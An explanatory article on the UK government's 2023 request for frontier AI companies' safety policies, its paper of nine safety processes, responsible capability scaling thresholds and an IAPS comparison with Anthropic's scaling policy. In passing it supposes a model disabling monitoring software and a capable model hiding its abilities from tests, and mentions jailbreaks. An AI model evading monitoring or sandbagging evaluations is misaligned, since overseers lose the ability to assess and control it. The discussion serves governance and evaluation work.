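# The UK government's 2023 request for AI companies' safety policies

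## Background and the request of September 2023

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK's Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, asked several leading artificial intelligence companies to set out how they kept their most powerful models safe, though no law required them to answer. She was preparing for the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their submissions on 27 October, and Inflection followed within days. Also on 27 October, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which described nine kinds of safety process that readers could compare with the submissions.

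### Frontier AI, safety frameworks and the first promises

The UK Government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many different tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because this definition depends on what the most advanced models can do at the time, a system that meets it one year may not meet it the next. The definition contains no figure for size, cost or computing power, and officials said they were still working out where the frontier lay. They were most concerned that people would misuse such models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and that humans would lose control of advanced systems. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to existing international bodies and domestic policy.

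Not every company used the word "frontier" in the same way. The government's definition covered systems already in public use, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, but Google DeepMind (2023) used the word in its submission for a next generation of models that it was still anticipating. A company using Google DeepMind's definition could answer a question about frontier models by describing its plans, since nobody had yet released such models.

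A safety framework is a company document that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards and decisions. It might commit the company to withholding a model until stronger protections are in place if tests show that the model gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, compares these documents in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first element it lists is the capability threshold, a level of ability that would pose severe risk and so require new mitigations (measures that lower the risk). The term "safety framework" spread later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines twelve companies' frameworks from the period after a second summit, held in Seoul in 2024. In September 2023 there was one published company policy of this kind and one proposal.

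The proposal came from ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became METR. It suggested that developers adopt "responsible scaling policies", in which they would say beforehand which capabilities required stronger protection and would stop scaling up if that protection was not ready. In a much later governance document, OpenAI credits METR with introducing the idea.

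Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. It set out a ladder of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safety procedures. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its submission, Anthropic described the policy's most notable element as a commitment to pause scaling, delay deployment, or both, whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow the procedures for their level. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the policy as the original example of its kind.

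The government's phrase was "responsible capability scaling". IAPS explains it similarly, as a developer specifying rising levels of risk and attaching stricter responses to each.

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had also given the White House a broader set of voluntary commitments on AI safety. Rowe reported in *Biden on AI* that they undertook, among other things, to have their systems tested inside and outside the company before release, share information on managing risks with one another and with governments, make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. These commitments also had no legal force. They matter for judging the UK's exercise because the UK later listed submissions from the same seven companies, if Google DeepMind is counted as Google.

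### The UK's position

In March 2023 the British government decided not to legislate for AI yet. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the decision to several prime ministers' preference for regulating the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, through existing regulators, guidance and voluntary measures. The government's white paper that month, a formal statement of policy plans, proposed five principles for existing regulators to apply. The government considered specific regulation of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many purposes) premature because it might stifle innovation. More than 400 individuals and organisations responded to the white paper, and the government postponed its reply until it could take the summit's results into account.

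Meanwhile the government was building up expertise. Early in 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, initially meant to secure British capabilities and encourage adoption. Its direction changed over the summer under a new chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Donelan described its work to Parliament on 19 September in a written statement headed *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (UK Parliament, 2023). She said its advisory board included Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the scaling-policy proposal. The idea could plausibly have reached the government's list of questions through him, though her statement does not connect the two.

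In May 2023 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the executives discussed the severity of the risk and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. Sunak announced one in June. Three of the companies that Donelan asked for safety policies in September had therefore encouraged the summit for which she wanted them, which makes their readiness to reply less surprising.

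The government published five objectives for the summit in early September:

1. to reach a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
2. to agree how international collaboration on safety would continue, including support for national and international frameworks;
3. to identify appropriate measures for individual organisations to take;
4. to find areas for joint safety research, such as evaluating models and developing standards;
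5. to show how safe development could let people use AI for good around the world.

The request falls under the third objective. Delegates needed some account of what developers were doing in order to discuss what developers ought to do, and in autumn 2023 much of that information was internal to the companies.

### Who asked, when and for what

The UK Government's announcement of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, attributes the request to the Technology Secretary and dates it to "last month". Google DeepMind also dates the Secretary of State's request to September and refers to "your letter". The exact day is less certain. techUK's *Government reveals AI Safety Summit Ambitions* reported that formal engagement with countries and frontier AI organisations began on 4 September, led by Donelan with the prime minister's two summit representatives, Matt Clifford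 and Jonathan Black. Donelan did not mention the letter in her statement to Parliament on 19 September. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* states that the company gave its responses in a letter dated 5 October. Anthropic therefore had between a few days and about a month to reply, depending on when in September the request went out.

The request almost certainly came too late to prompt Anthropic's RSP, which was published on 19 September. A letter sent that month would have left at most eighteen days to draft and approve a policy with graded safety levels. The section on scaling in Anthropic's submission first praises the British government's advocacy, then states the company's own wish that every frontier developer adopt such a policy, and continues: "This motivated the publication" of the RSP. "This" more naturally refers to Anthropic's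 own wish, and the dates support that reading. Earlier conversations with officials may have had some influence.

The companies' replies allow a partial reconstruction of the letter. According to Google DeepMind, Donelan's questions ranged from processes already embedded across the company to practices it was still building or exploring for future models. Anthropic described the request as enquiries about "internal" policy, while Microsoft (2023) called it the "AI Safety Policies Request". Meta's *AI safety policies for safety summit* called it a "Request for Guidance on AI Safety policies", which could imply that officials wanted advice.

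It is unclear whether the September letter asked the companies to publish anything. Anthropic first answered by letter and later published the same responses. Google DeepMind's submission still reads like correspondence. It refers to "this letter", and its introduction ends by saying that the company looks forward to continuing the discussion "with you". The government has said both that it asked companies to "outline" their policies and, on the page introducing its paper, that it encouraged them to publish those policies. All of this is consistent with a private inquiry in September that became a public exercise by late October, but also with a letter that asked for publication from the start.

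AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, also lists different dates for the submissions, with 20 October for Meta (2023), 26 October for OpenAI (2023) and Microsoft's submission, and 27 October for Google DeepMind's. These may be the dates on the documents rather than the days they appeared online, since the government announced all six together on 27 October.

### Seven areas or nine

Google DeepMind writes that Donelan asked about "7 areas" of safety and responsibility, but the government, Anthropic and Microsoft all say nine. The government gives that number in the list of company policies that accompanies its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Microsoft explains in a blog post of 27 October, *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023), that it organised its policies by the nine areas the government was focused on.

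The areas range from responsible capability scaling to controls on training data. The headings on model reporting, security controls and identifying AI-generated material are the same, apart from capital letters and commas, in the government's list and in the submissions of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The headings for model evaluations and data controls differ only trivially. We can infer something about the letter from the differences in the remaining four.

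| Government's list | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Responsible Capability Scaling | Responsible Capabilities Scaling | Preparedness Framework |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Same as the government | Adds "Found after Model Release" | Adds "found after model release" |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Same as the government | "Post-Deployment Monitoring for Patterns of Misuse", joined to the vulnerabilities heading | "Post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse" |
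| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Same as the government | Priority Research and Investment on Societal, Safety and Security Risks | Priority research and investment on societal, safety, and security risks |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both use three long phrases that do not appear in the government's list. Two rival companies are unlikely to have chosen the same wording independently. The simplest explanation is that both copied it from the letter, and that officials shortened and reworded the headings before 27 October. Anthropic's headings follow the later wording, so it may have relabelled its October answers for publication. OpenAI made one real departure, deliberately choosing "Preparedness Framework" over a name with "scaling" in it because, it said, a model's capabilities can rise sharply without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms.

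None of this produces the number seven. Google DeepMind's submission has eight headings on safety, because it merges vulnerabilities with misuse monitoring, and a ninth called "AI for Good", which has no counterpart in the government's list. Its cross-references give Section 5 for monitoring after release, Section 6 for security and Section 7 for watermarking, each one place later than the published order. They suggest that an earlier draft had a separate section on misuse monitoring, which would have made nine safety sections. The evidence is weak, because another cross-reference, to the section on research, fits the published order. The discrepancy remains unexplained. "7 areas" may be a slip, or Google DeepMind may have received a differently worded letter or counted the areas in its own way.

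Microsoft writes that many of the nine areas relate to the commitments it had published in July, and it notes the connection at the start of each section. Much of what the UK asked about was therefore work the companies had already promised the White House they would do. The most distinctive addition was responsible capability scaling, which called for thresholds to be set in advance. The government's press release called this "a new framework" that several companies were already putting into action, which somewhat overstated their progress. Anthropic had a published policy, but OpenAI was still developing its framework, and Google DeepMind described its own as something it was exploring.

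### Who received it, and what force it had

The press release names six companies. So does the Press Association's report of the same day, which *The Independent* carried as *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (The Independent). The government's list of policies has seven entries, the extra one being Inflection, a US start-up that had signed the White House commitments. Inflection was late. It must have joined the list by 31 October, because a forum post of that evening, by So8res (2023), in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, already counts seven companies. (So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.)

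The government's list shows which companies answered, but others may also have received a letter. The French developer Mistral AI and Elon Musk's xAI took part in the summit's session on safety testing, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), yet neither has an entry. Donelan may have asked them and got no answer, or she may have written only to the White House signatories. The difference matters considerably when judging what the request achieved, because seven replies would be full compliance if she wrote to seven companies but would mean some refused if she wrote to nine or ten.

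The request had no legal force. The government cited no statutory power and announced no penalty for companies that did not respond. According to a note in the press release, the processes in the accompanying paper "do not represent government policy that must be enacted" and are a point of reference for companies writing policies and a companion for people reading them. After the King's Speech that autumn, in which the government set out its programme of bills, Donelan told a parliamentary committee that she expected no AI bill in that session.

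Any pressure on companies to take part came from publicity. The summit website, a copy of which survives as the UK Government's *Policy Updates* (2023), has the same nine links under each company's name, one for each area. A company that declined would have been missing from a page that included its competitors, in the week when ministers and journalists were looking at it. It is hard to say how much this influenced the companies. Those that had made similar promises in Washington in July had little to lose by describing them again for the UK government.

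The submissions were the companies' own accounts of their practice, and the government did not claim to have checked them. Sunak had pointed to this weakness in a speech at the Royal Society the day before they came out. He said that the only people testing frontier models for safety were the ones building them, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also said that the UK would not "rush to regulate". In the press release, Hogarth called the added transparency "a first step towards providing assurance".

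### From 26 October to 2 November

The public part of the exercise fitted into eight days.

- Thursday 26 October: Sunak gave his speech and announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models. The government published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI.
- Friday 27 October: the government released its paper on safety processes and announced the six submissions. The Press Association's report was on LBC's site, as *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023), by 11:24 that morning.
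- Monday 30 October: non-profit organisations and trade unions sent Sunak an open letter, which the Open Rights Group, Connected by Data and the Trades Union Congress had coordinated. The law firm Allen & Overy mentions it among criticisms of the guest list in Allen & Overy's *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*.
- Tuesday 31 October: officials added the names of confirmed attendees to the page for the summit's introduction, the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023). By the end of the day Inflection's policy was on the government's list.
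- Wednesday 1 November: the summit opened. The participating governments issued the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the risks of AI, and the UK published summaries of the first day's discussions in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).
- Thursday 2 November: government and company leaders discussed safety testing, and the UK published a statement of the outcome. It also published an overview of the new institute, which Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, presented to a House of Lords committee as the taskforce's permanent successor.

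Ministers had said they wanted the material, published on 27 October, to inform the discussions at Bletchley Park. People outside government had a weekend and two working days to compare six long documents with a paper covering nine areas and then put questions to those attending.

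## The government's paper on nine safety processes

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists practices that developers of frontier AI could use to manage risk. The UK Government described it as "a potential menu" for the few developers with the most advanced systems. It did not recommend or require any particular combination of practices, and left each company to judge which suited its models. Officials expected that they had missed some useful measures, and warned that some they had included might prove technically infeasible or undesirable.

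### Status and authorship

The paper is firmer than this description suggests. Each of the 42 practices is headed by an instruction, such as "Conduct thorough risk assessments", although the paragraphs underneath often use "could" and "may". Officials also offered the paper as a guide to "what good policy might look like", which is closer to a standard than to a list of options.

Outside readers used the paper as a standard within days. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023) described the 42 practices as ones frontier companies "should be following" and scored the submissions against them. IAPS also calls them best practices, and in March 2024 it considered the part on capability scaling the most detailed guidance available from an authoritative source. Both readings go beyond what the government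 claimed, but they are understandable. Officials described the paper as the world's first overview of safety processes for frontier AI, so anyone comparing the companies had few other official lists to use.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, nine organisations and four Oxford academics helped civil servants by commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices. The organisations include the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center, the US research organisation RAND and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society. No AI developer is on the list, but the government showed the paper to the companies before publishing it. The acknowledgements do not record how the companies responded or whether officials changed anything as a result.

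Of the names in the acknowledgements, the Alignment Research Center is the most useful for tracing where the paper's main idea came from. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Anthropic developed its RSP with METR, which was then the Center's evaluation team and published its own broader proposal later the same month. The Center therefore contributed to Anthropic's policy, the general proposal and the government's guidance within six weeks. The acknowledgements do not show who suggested which practice, but the Center probably influenced the scaling chapter. If so, the resemblance between Anthropic's policy and the guidance is weak evidence that the government and the company would have reached the same view separately.

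The contributors' list also affects how much weight to give one early endorsement. The government's press release quoted Adam Leon Smith of BCS, the professional body for computing, who said that the processes set "a new bar for research and development". The list includes BCS under its older name, the British Computer Society, but the press release does not mention that BCS contributed to the paper.

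The government said on the page listing the companies' policies that the paper would need regular updating. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also expected later editions, and suggested tightening some of the wording in them. On a January 2026 copy of the government's page, the update log lists only the original publication on 27 October 2023.

### One new area, six promises and two additions

The government divided the paper into nine areas and gave each a summary, some background and a set of numbered practices. Six of the areas correspond to commitments that companies had made at the White House in July. Officials thought those commitments would probably not be enough to manage the risks, so they added two areas, on misuse and training data. They listed the remaining area, responsible capability scaling, first. The table gives the number of practices in each area and its length in the government's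 PDF edition.

| Area | Origin | Practices | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | New framework | 7 | 6 |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | White House commitments | 4 | 4 |
| Model reporting and information sharing | White House commitments | 3 | 5 |
| Security controls including securing model weights | White House commitments | 8 | 5 |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | White House commitments | 3 | 3 |
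| Identifiers of AI-generated material | White House commitments | 3 | 2 |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | White House commitments | 4 | 3 |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Added by the government | 6 | 4 |
| Data input controls and audits | Added by the government | 4 | 4 |

The number of practices in an area is a poor measure of how much it requires of companies. Research on risks has four practices, one of which is simply to conduct research that advances AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues found that every company they examined met this practice, and suspected that its wording was too broad. Responsible capability scaling has only seven practices, but IAPS counted 27 narrower recommendations within them.

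The areas also overlap. Scaling decisions draw on the results of model evaluations and data audits, and many of the safeguards a company might promise come from the security and misuse areas. Responsible capability scaling is meant to provide a rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to train or release, which a company could lack even if it had good processes in the other eight areas.

### Responsible capability scaling

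The government explained in its press release that firms taking this approach would say in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause. The approach covers training as well as release, because a model can cause harm before it goes on sale if someone steals or leaks it, or while the company's own staff are using it.

The government suggests that a developer might aim to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. To illustrate the seven practices, suppose that a company adopts this aim and counts how many of twenty practice computer networks a model can break into without human help. The test and its numbers are hypothetical.

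The company begins with a risk assessment before training the model. It draws on tests of earlier models, recent research, forecasts and specialist advice, and considers the model's likely benefits. The government wants this assessment to cover every plausible and consequential risk, including severe harms that are unlikely. In the example, the company's existing model breaks into one network out of twenty, and security specialists expect the next one to break into four to eight. The company therefore needs to protect the new model from theft during training. It assesses the risk again before release, keeps monitoring the model afterwards and considers a fresh assessment if it trains the model further or connects it to new tools.

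The company needs to define its aim more precisely, because people could easily disagree about what counts as a "significant" increase in risk. The government asks developers to tie each risk threshold to specific, testable observations, so that different people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Here, the threshold might be breaking into ten of the twenty networks. The government also recommends a lower "buffer" threshold, since a model's abilities may grow considerably between tests. If the company sets its buffer at five networks, it has to start strengthening its protections well before a model reaches ten.

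The government considers it unlikely that any set of tests defined in advance could detect every risk reliably enough. It suggests that companies also consider surprising behaviour in open-ended testing, expert forecasts and what a model could do in combination with other models or tools. A model that broke into only three networks might still be a concern if it had also found a way to switch off the monitoring software. The government also proposes that companies consult outsiders about their thresholds, and perhaps publish the thresholds, because much of the risk falls on people outside the company.

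The company then has to commit in advance to mitigations for each threshold. At five networks, it might promise to tighten security around the model weights and let fewer staff use them. At ten, it might promise not to let customers use the model until it had filters to block requests for help with attacks and a way to check customers' identities. Once these measures are in place, the company assesses the remaining risk. It might have a red team try to get past the filters, then repeat the network test on the version that customers would use. If the risk is still too high, the company needs further measures.

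The government leaves companies to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. It mentions one possible criterion, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires judging cost and effort rather than applying a fixed limit. It also asks companies to inform the relevant authorities when a model reaches a threshold, and again before deployment, after they have applied their mitigations and assessed the remaining risk.

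Release should proceed in stages, starting with the easiest to reverse. The company in the example could let its own security team use the model first, then a small group of trusted customers, and only later the public through an API, an interface that lets people use a model while the company keeps control of it. Giving the model internet access would be a further stage with its own risks. Publishing the weights would come last, if at all, because the company could not recall them. The government adds that just having some models may be dangerous if the company cannot protect them adequately, so mitigations may have to start before anyone uses the model, even internally.

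The practice on pausing is for companies to "make preparations to pause", which sounds weaker than a promise to pause. The stronger obligation comes from the mitigations, because a company that has promised to continue only with certain safeguards in place has to stop if it does not have them. Preparation makes that promise easier to keep. In the cyber example, the company would warn customers that it might have to restrict access, and would plan how they would manage without the model. If a training run then produced a model that broke into ten networks before the new security was ready, the company could stop the run, having already planned for the consequences.

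The government does not say how long a pause should last, who could end it or what a company should do if its competitors carry on. IAPS notes that customers might move from a company that has paused to a less careful one, and suggests that a company that passes an important threshold may need to inform its rivals so that they can check their own models. The government's paper does ask companies to share details of their risk assessments and mitigations with one another and with government, while protecting commercially sensitive information. The company in the example might explain its network test to rivals, give officials the full results and publish a short summary that would not help an attacker.

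The last practice concerns responsibilities inside the company and checks from outside. The board might approve the scaling policy, and a named executive might be responsible for the decision to release the model. The government recommends separating roles in risk management, so the team under pressure to finish the model should not be the only one judging whether it is safe. An outside auditor could repeat the test on the twenty networks and confirm that the promised filters exist. Without such a check, the public would have only the company's word that it had followed its policy.

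*From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that a legal requirement for responsible capability scaling should probably remain fairly abstract for now. It could require developers to maintain and follow a policy without prescribing every threshold. IAPS wants government or an industry body to develop standard thresholds eventually. The two positions are compatible if the science improves, but until standard thresholds exist, an abstract rule would let companies choose thresholds that their models were unlikely to reach.

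Nate Soares objects to the approach itself. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, he argues that no current way of scaling frontier AI is responsible, and that developers have the default backwards because they keep building stronger systems unless some vaguely described condition is met. He would prefer them to stay where they are unless specified indicators showed that they really needed to go further. He still welcomed companies naming conditions for a pause as a first step. Whether readers accept his broader argument depends mainly on how dangerous they think the next generation of models will be. Soares does not share the assumption behind the government's approach that a company can usually detect danger and respond in time.

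### Anthropic's policy beside the guidance

The most detailed comparison of the paper with a company's policy is IAPS's study of Anthropic's RSP. Its four researchers each chose six recommendations on capability scaling that they considered essential to reducing catastrophic risk. They kept the eight that at least two of them had chosen, combined two on thresholds, and compared the RSP with the paper on the resulting seven subjects without giving scores. Anthropic had published the RSP more than a month before the government's paper, so the gaps they found are not failures to follow existing guidance.

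Anthropic modelled the RSP's safety levels on those for biological laboratories. In the version that IAPS examined, Anthropic placed its current models at level 2 and was preparing the measures for level 3, which would apply to models with low-level autonomous abilities or a substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse. It had only tentative ideas for level 4.

| Government recommendation | What IAPS found in Anthropic's policy | What IAPS suggested |
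|---|---|---|
| Assess risks rigorously | Tests of present models and forecasts of future ones | Research on tests that underestimate a model's abilities |
| Monitor during development and after deployment | Tests every three months and after each fourfold rise in computing power; automated detection after release | More monitoring after release, with people involved |
| Define testable thresholds | Safety levels with loosely worded triggers | Lower, more specific limits for each type of risk |
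| Commit to mitigations in advance | Required safeguards, with targets for reducing risk | More detail on safeguards against misuse |
| Inform government when a model reaches a threshold | Consultation only in an extreme emergency | Notice at a specified, lower level of risk |
| Prepare to pause | A commitment to plan for a pause | Similar commitments from other companies |
| Include outside verification | Audits at level 4 | Outside checks of test results from level 3 |

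Anthropic's policy was generally strongest on what the company would do internally and weakest on accountability to others. It fell particularly far short on informing government. IAPS found that the policy mentioned contact with governments only for an emergency in which Anthropic wanted to loosen its own restrictions, for example because a rogue state was recklessly building a dangerous model. The government recommended that companies report their own models much earlier, even if nobody else was doing anything dangerous.

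IAPS devotes the most space to thresholds. It says Anthropic's level 3 refers to a "significant increase" in catastrophic misuse, and objects that experts could easily disagree about what counts as one. The government's cyberattack example uses almost the same language, but officials then ask companies to turn such an aim into something they can test. Anthropic had begun doing this by the time it released Claude 3 in 2024. Its level 3 boundary for autonomous abilities was a model passing at least half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding in at least one attempt in ten. Two observers could agree on whether a model had met that condition, but IAPS notes that it is hard to say what the result would mean for society.

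IAPS suggests borrowing limits from other dangerous industries. It cites a survey of the maximum risk that regulators in various countries accept for accidents killing at least 1,000 people, which ranges from one such accident in 10,000 years to one in 10 billion years. Anthropic's tentative level 4 for misuse would begin when AI became the main source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. IAPS also cites an estimate that, even without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is above one in 100 per year. If AI had to add a similar risk before Anthropic's strictest rules applied, the company would be tolerating about 100 times the risk allowed by the most permissive limit in the survey.

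Another problem with a relative threshold is that it moves when the risk without AI changes. If the risk of biological attacks without AI rose to 10 per cent a year, AI would have to create an equally large risk before level 4 applied. If the risk without AI fell, a model could reach level 4 without becoming more dangerous. IAPS therefore prefers a limit on the absolute risk that AI adds.

This is a strong argument against Anthropic's wording, but the proposed replacement looks hard to use. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a risk of one in 10,000 per year. IAPS acknowledges that such small probabilities are difficult to measure, calls its figures tentative and recommends qualitative thresholds alongside them. The government also allows both probability estimates and qualitative judgements. A company would probably still rely on something like the network test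 and argue about how its results relate to the level of risk society should accept.

In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with something approaching a responsible policy for deploying future models, but thought nobody had come close to one for deciding which models to train. Anthropic's policy did require tests during training and a pause if safeguards were not ready, so his criticism makes more sense as a demand for stricter conditions at an earlier stage, where the government also asks for a risk assessment.

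The Future of Life Institute's *Governance Scorecard* (2023), published at the time of the summit, made a much cruder comparison. It rated several policies and proposals against the same 12 yes-or-no criteria. The government's paper and Anthropic's policy received identical marks, passing five. Both passed for not exempting open-source models, large language models or military systems, and both failed the criterion on advocating a global body to oversee AI safety. The Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had contributed to the government's paper. The scorecard cannot distinguish a company's commitments about its own conduct from a government's list of suggestions, so the identical marks are little guide to how useful either document would be. A document may also pass some criteria by not mentioning a subject, as the government's paper does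 not discuss military systems.

### The other eight areas

The four practices on model evaluations and red teaming cover dangerous abilities, loss of control, harms to society and the security of the system itself. The most demanding part concerns outside evaluators. The UK Government wants companies to give them versions of a model without its safety mitigations, where possible, because a user may find a way round those mitigations or a thief may remove them. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular purpose) and compare it with related models from the same company. They need enough time for the work and permission to discuss their findings, within limits. In July the companies had promised outside testing in general terms, but readers could use this list to ask whether the testers had enough access to find anything serious.

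Giving evaluators access to a model without safeguards is risky because the model would be valuable to a thief. The government therefore suggests that evaluators use the model through an interface that prevents them from copying it, unless they can show that their security is good enough. It also wants evaluators to be independent of the company, and describes the market for such work as still young.

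The three model reporting practices would change the relationship between companies and governments more than most of the other practices in the paper. Before training a model, a company would tell the relevant authorities what it planned to build, how much computing power it might use, where that computing power was located and who supplied it. It would also describe the training data and use evidence from smaller models to justify the risk of the full training run. It would report important changes during training and provide a fuller account at release. The public would receive less detail, and rival companies would receive mainly general lessons. The government also asks companies to report near misses, including cases where an unreleased system came close to causing substantial harm.

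Officials acknowledged that governments were still working out which national or international institutions should receive this information, and that this limited what companies could share. A company could reasonably have answered in October 2023 that it supported early reporting but did not know where to send the reports.

The security chapter lists eight practices, the most of any area. They include checking suppliers, logging what users put into AI systems, preparing for incidents and guarding against threats from the company's own staff. The request on insiders, perhaps the hardest to carry out well, calls for board-level responsibility and suitable screening of everyone with access to important assets, including temporary workers and contractors. Much of the chapter adapts established advice from British security agencies to AI. Although its title includes "securing model weights",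 the chapter does not specify how capable an attacker a company should be able to keep out, so two companies could both claim to follow it while preparing for very different attackers.

The paper lists three practices for handling vulnerabilities. Software companies already invite outsiders to report security flaws, sometimes for a reward, and the government wants AI companies to accept reports on a much wider range of problems. These include jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions), bias, leaks of private data from a model and behaviour its developers did not intend. Deciding what to disclose is difficult. A software company can often fix a flaw before publishing it, but an AI company may not know how to fix a jailbreak, and publishing it could help attackers. The government asks companies to develop public rules for these decisions and a way to warn authorities and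 other affected organisations.

The paper's three practices for identifying AI-generated material are among its least certain. It recommends that companies research ways to identify such material and explore watermarks, which are signals hidden in text, images or video that a detector can recognise. Text is especially difficult to watermark because another AI system can paraphrase it and remove the signal. The most ambitious suggestion is a database of a model's outputs that regulators and other outsiders could search, possibly using a common standard so that one search covered several companies. To protect privacy, the database could store a mathematical fingerprint of each output instead of the output itself. The government accepts that any identifier could be evaded and might not work on a large scale, but hopes that combining several methods would make deception harder.

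The government lists four research practices for companies, covering technical safety, defensive tools, effects on society and the publication of results. It says companies may need to delay a release until tools to defend against its likely harms are available. Such a delay could be costly, especially if another organisation, such as a social media company, had to install the tools. The government also suggests that companies give researchers fair access to models and not refuse it because they expect criticism. Soares found this area slightly misdirected. He thought companies that promised to "identify and address" risks were assuming they could fix each problem as it appeared, when they might instead discover that the whole method of building these models was unsafe.

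Preventing misuse is the larger of the government's two additions, with six practices. Several apply to models offered through an API, where companies could filter requests and answers, limit suspicious users and check the identity of people who want riskier kinds of access. In the most demanding practice, the government asks companies to prepare to withdraw a model rapidly or return to an earlier version if people are causing severe harm with it. It suggests rehearsing this from time to time and deciding in advance who can authorise it. Withdrawal is much harder once hospitals or other businesses depend on the model, so companies would need to warn customers beforehand. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues judged that none of the six submissions they reviewed met this practice.

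The paper also notes that filters may block legitimate discussions and that long-term records of users' requests may intrude on their privacy. An automated system might flag a safety researcher or someone seeking help with self-harm as suspicious. The government therefore asks companies to study samples of blocked material, measure how often filters make mistakes and let users appeal against restrictions.

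The first of the four practices on training data covers how companies collect it. A company would also check its data for information about weapons, personal details, harmful material and bias, and would sometimes remove what it found. It would check the data that customers use to fine-tune its models too. The last and hardest request is to let independent auditors examine the training data, which companies regard as valuable intellectual property. The government proposes using technical methods to limit what auditors see, or giving them artificial data with the sensitive information removed. Artificial data would protect the company, but auditors would learn less about the real data.

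Removing dangerous information from the training data may not be enough. The government notes that a model may still infer it from the data that remains. For example, a model trained without instructions for a weapon may learn enough chemistry from other data to help someone make one. Data controls can add protection, but a company would still need to evaluate the finished model to find out what it can do.

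### Open weights and uncertain tests

The paper says that a company that publishes its model weights cannot recall the model, and that users may be able to remove its safeguards or give it new and dangerous abilities. It also says that open models have significant benefits for researchers, including those working on safety, and that these benefits may sometimes outweigh the risks. It does not say how a company should decide whether they do for a particular model.

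This uncertainty matters more because of the misuse chapter, which concentrates on models that companies offer through APIs. The government acknowledges that many of the chapter's methods are unavailable to developers that publish weights. Such a developer can try to enforce its licence, but it cannot reliably filter every request or withdraw every copy. It might conclude that these practices do not apply to it. A critic could reply that losing them is a good reason not to publish the weights of a high-risk model. The paper gives some support to both views, so anyone using it to judge a company such as Meta has to choose between them.

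By February 2024, the government had not settled the question of open release for the most powerful systems. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its reply to the consultation on the white paper, listed it among the questions that countries would have to work through. Soares had wanted the government to say much more plainly that companies could not keep publishing the weights of increasingly capable models indefinitely.

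Uncertainty about model evaluations affects all of responsible capability scaling. Officials acknowledge that many important properties have no accepted tests yet, and that it is unclear how reliable or predictive the current tests are. IAPS gives the example of researchers who found that a language model performed better when they offered it a $300,000 tip for a better answer. An evaluator who does not try such small changes in wording may underestimate a model. A more capable model might also have an incentive to hide what it can do.

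In the cyberattack example, a model might break into four networks in the company's test but six with better instructions. The company would believe the model was below the buffer of five when the model had already passed it. A lower buffer would reduce the danger, but nobody would know how low to set it without knowing how much the test missed. The government therefore recommends conservative thresholds and wider evidence, and expects companies to improve their methods over time.

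Soares thought that the government's requests lacked independent assessments of the risk from each company and a plan for what to do if tests revealed a danger that nobody could fix. He was responding to the government's short descriptions of the nine areas. The full paper does ask for outside evaluators and verification, but Soares wanted a panel of independent actuaries, whose estimates would help decide whether a company should be allowed to continue. Under the paper's approach, the company still sets its own thresholds and decides whether to proceed.

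His point about planning is harder to answer. If one company paused because its model was too dangerous, smaller groups might be only slightly behind and might not stop. The paper asks companies to tell the authorities when a model reaches a risk threshold, but does not describe what the authorities would then do.

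## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted

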